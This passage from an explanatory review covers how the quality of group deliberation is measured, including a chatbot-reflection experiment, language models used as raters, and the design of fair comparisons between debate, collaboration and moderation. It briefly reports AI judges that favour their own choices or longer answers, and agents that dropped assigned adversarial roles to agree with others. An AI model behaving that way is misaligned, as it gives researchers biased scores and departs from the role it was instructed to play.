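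The AI groups also started with about a third of the human groups' diversity of opinion, so they had fewer differences to work through. In a small trial, giving agents distinct personas raised their diversity above the human level but did not improve their scores on the index. Flechtner suggests using the index to test mediators such as the Habermas Machine. The index could help show whether participants have integrated each other's reasons or the machine has only found wording that everyone accepts.

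The index can score random answers as consistent, a weakness that matters for AI-generated answers. If both correlations are close to zero, they are also close to each other, which the index counts as consistency. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) simulated people who answered at random and found average scores of 0.39 for 30 people and 0.68 for 100. Veri calculated the correlations differently from Flechtner, so these figures may not apply exactly to Flechtner's method. A proposed correction gives less weight to weak correlations and lowers the scores to 0.13 and $-0.09$. But the printed formula shrinks the differences between correlations, which would raise the scores, so the reported results must come from a different calculation.

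### Reflecting with a chatbot before a discussion

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used the Discourse Quality Index to test whether AI-guided reflection before a discussion can improve it. The final sample was 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition.

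Participants first read a short briefing and gave their opinion. They then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, reflecting in writing on their own, or watching an unrelated video. Everyone in a group had done the same activity.

The chatbot followed a proposal by Revel and Pénigaud for AI that helps people reflect without steering them. Manon Revel was one of the experiment's senior authors. The chatbot asked people what their view rested on, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed not to argue for either side and to keep its replies to two or three sentences. The written exercise covered the same three points.

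The table gives the differences in discourse quality as Cohen's $d$, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with both sides | One-sided groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot and written reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written reflection and video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The chatbot's advantages were statistically significant across all groups and in the 303 groups that included both supporters and opponents. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group (50% would mean no effect). The benefit seemed to disappear in the 88 groups without opposing views, but with so few groups, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of the same size.

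No single component of the index rose significantly compared with the video groups. The chatbot groups gave better justifications than the written-reflection groups, although this result is not corrected for the number of comparisons. Afterwards, they also reported slightly more empathy for opponents, and a better understanding of opponents' reasons, than the written-reflection groups did. Written reflection lowered people's ratings of their own understanding of the policy compared with the video group, and their opinions became slightly more extreme.

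The chatbot affected when people changed their opinions, but not how much they changed them overall. Before the discussion, 30.1% of the chatbot group had changed their rating, compared with 23.0% after written reflection and 17.4% after the video. By the end, ratings in all three groups had moved by about the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale.

The study doesn't show that better discussions led to more correct conclusions, because the policies had no answer key and the researchers did not score whether participants' factual claims were true. Under the index, giving two complete but false reasons scores higher than giving a single true reason.

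It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of reflection. More people in the chatbot group looked up outside information, sometimes at the chatbot's suggestion, so they may have known more. It doesn't compare debate with collaboration or moderation either, because all the groups held the same kind of discussion.

### Language models as raters

The transcripts in this experiment contained 10,486 messages, so Li, Qian and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, score them. To check the model's scores, they asked three people to rate each of 108 messages. On the 89 messages that both the people and the model considered relevant, their total scores had a correlation of 0.70. The scores matched exactly on only 14.6% of these messages and were within one point of each other on 48.3%.

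The correlation between the people's codes and the model's was 0.74 for the level of justification but only 0.05 for respect for groups. The people and the model agreed on respect for groups 73% of the time, but most messages received the same code, which left little variation to compare.

Averaging over many groups mostly cancels random errors of this kind, but not systematic ones. Systematic error is a concern here because Gemma was both the chatbot and the rater. If talking to Gemma led people to phrase their points in ways that Gemma rates highly, the scores could rise without any improvement in the deliberation. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave similar group scores, with a correlation of 0.88, but Google makes both models, so they may have similar biases.

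Shizgal and colleagues had six models from different developers rate 100 transcripts. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.40 for the Discourse Quality Index and was only 0.08 for the level of justification. Their task may have been harder than Gemma's because they rated passages of up to 1,500 words, which could contain many speakers and arguments, while Gemma rated single messages.

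Agreement was higher, at 0.57 to 0.58, with scoring schemes that a model had derived from sample transcripts. The models' scores agreed most on categories such as respect and orderly procedure. A scheme can therefore become more reliable by measuring features that are easier to see, even if they matter less.

To check whether the schemes measured quality, the researchers compared the scores with another model's overall judgements and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.66. That model had matched human labels on 82% of 50 test exchanges, but the researchers had discarded exchanges on which the annotators disagreed. Most of the evidence that the schemes are valid is therefore one model's agreement with other models.

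Human agreement isn't a perfect standard either. *PRAIB* (2026) reports that human reviewers on academic review panels agreed only slightly to fairly well. Adding an AI reviewer lowered agreement for most models tested, though not for GPT-5.

Liu and Tian (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three people and five AI systems label messages from teachers. The AI systems agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with each other. But an expert who compared the labels without knowing their source preferred the human ones 51.5% of the time and the AI ones 48.5%, a difference that chance could explain. For several labels, the expert chose the AI interpretation over the human consensus. Researchers who treated human agreement as the standard would have counted those AI labels as mistakes.

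Raters can also mistake length or fluency for quality. Flechtner cites work by Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) in which model judges agreed on superficial features but missed the substance. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training study likewise favoured longer critiques.

The Discourse Quality Index makes this problem worse. A longer speech is more likely to include a second justification or a compliment, and one positive remark about a group earns the highest respect code even if negative remarks surround it. Researchers can test whether a rater rewards style by adding polite filler to a message, without changing its argument, and checking whether the score rises.

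### How the measure changes the ranking

Suppose the three residents had discussed the announcement in two other ways, starting from the same opinions. In a debate, Ana argues for the announcement and Cal argues against it, while Ben judges. Cal reveals the date because it helps him win. In a collaborative discussion, the residents share all four relevant facts, including the date, but Ana gives too much weight to a minor one and still favours the announcement. In the table, a rating below 4 counts as the right answer, and all the figures are invented.

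| Measure | Debate | Collaboration | Moderation | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final ratings (Ana, Ben, Cal) | 3, 1, 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 6, 6, 6 | – |
| Members with the right answer | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Debate |
| Largest gap between ratings | 2 | 3 | 0 | Moderation |
| Average change of opinion | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | Debate, if change is good |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | Moderation |
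| Inequality of speaking (Gini) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | Moderation |
| Relevant facts shared | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Collaboration |
| Discourse Quality Index (0–15) | 7 | 11 | 13 | Moderation |
| Deliberative Reason Index | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 or 0 | Depends on Cal |

Moderation ranks first on four measures, even though it is the only method that left everyone with the wrong answer. Averaging the measures into one score would hide this failure. The figures are invented, and different ones could have made moderation the most accurate method, so the table does not show which method is better in general.

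Some measures also favour one method over another because of how each method is set up. A debate's judge is supposed to listen, so the judge's silence makes speaking time less equal without making the debate worse. Debaters have little reason to praise each other's arguments, which lowers their respect scores. A moderator who asks for compromises raises the score for constructive politics even if one side is right.

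### Measuring quality without an answer key

Researchers have no answer key for whether the council should keep the lane, but they can check whether participants know the relevant facts, such as when the city measured the buses and how many parking spaces the lane removed. They can then ask the people affected, in private, whether they accept the decision, and ask again some weeks later. They should report the minority's answers separately, because average acceptance can be high even if every shopkeeper objects.

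Surveys before and after the discussion can show whether people's preferences became more consistent with their reasons. Researchers should also measure how much participants disagreed at the start, as Flechtner did. Otherwise, a group that never had real differences could appear to have resolved them.

Another test is whether the discussion changed the result. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes AI agents that propose and debate the clauses of a constitution. Separate agents then write one version from the original proposals alone and another that draws on the debate. If the two versions are practically the same, the debate contributed little, however thoughtful it sounded. If they differ, experts who don't know which is which can compare them, as in Liu and Tian's study.

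Researchers can also test a method on similar questions whose answers they know but the participants don't. For a council, these could be questions about past transport projects whose effects were later measured reliably. Success on these questions doesn't prove that the method will work on a new one, but repeated failure would be a good reason not to rely on it.

### Designing a fair comparison

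A comparison of debate, collaboration and moderation should vary only how the participants interact. Several of the earlier experiments also varied something else.

| What to hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Models | A method wins because its agents are more capable |
| Computing budget | A method wins because its agents get more attempts or longer answers |
| Information | A method wins because its agents can look up facts that others cannot |
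| Judge | One judge is stronger, or prefers answers that it chose itself |
| Training and prompt tuning | The researchers prepare their own method more carefully than its rivals |

Researchers need to take particular care with the judge because its role differs between methods. In *DeliberationBench*, GPT-4o largely graded its own choices, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a judge accepted almost everything the collaborating agents agreed on. Researchers should therefore have the same judge read the transcripts from every method, and also record each participant's private answer. The budget has to include both the moderator's and the judge's computation.

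Every method should answer the same questions, starting from the same initial answers. A single agent and a simple vote should receive the same total budget as the interactive methods, to show whether interaction helps. The comparison should also include an unmoderated version of the same discussion, because otherwise a benefit of discussion could be mistaken for a benefit of moderation.

Researchers also have to check that the agents follow their instructions. In *Can AI agents make law?*, two of the six model families failed to maintain an adversarial role, and one of them agreed with the other agents instead. A comparison that counted those exchanges as debates would have tested something closer to consensus-seeking.

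Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results. They should also count each group as one observation, because its members influence each other. Li, Qian and colleagues analysed their main result by group, so their 1,173 participants provided 391 observations. A study of 30 groups could easily miss an effect of the size they found.
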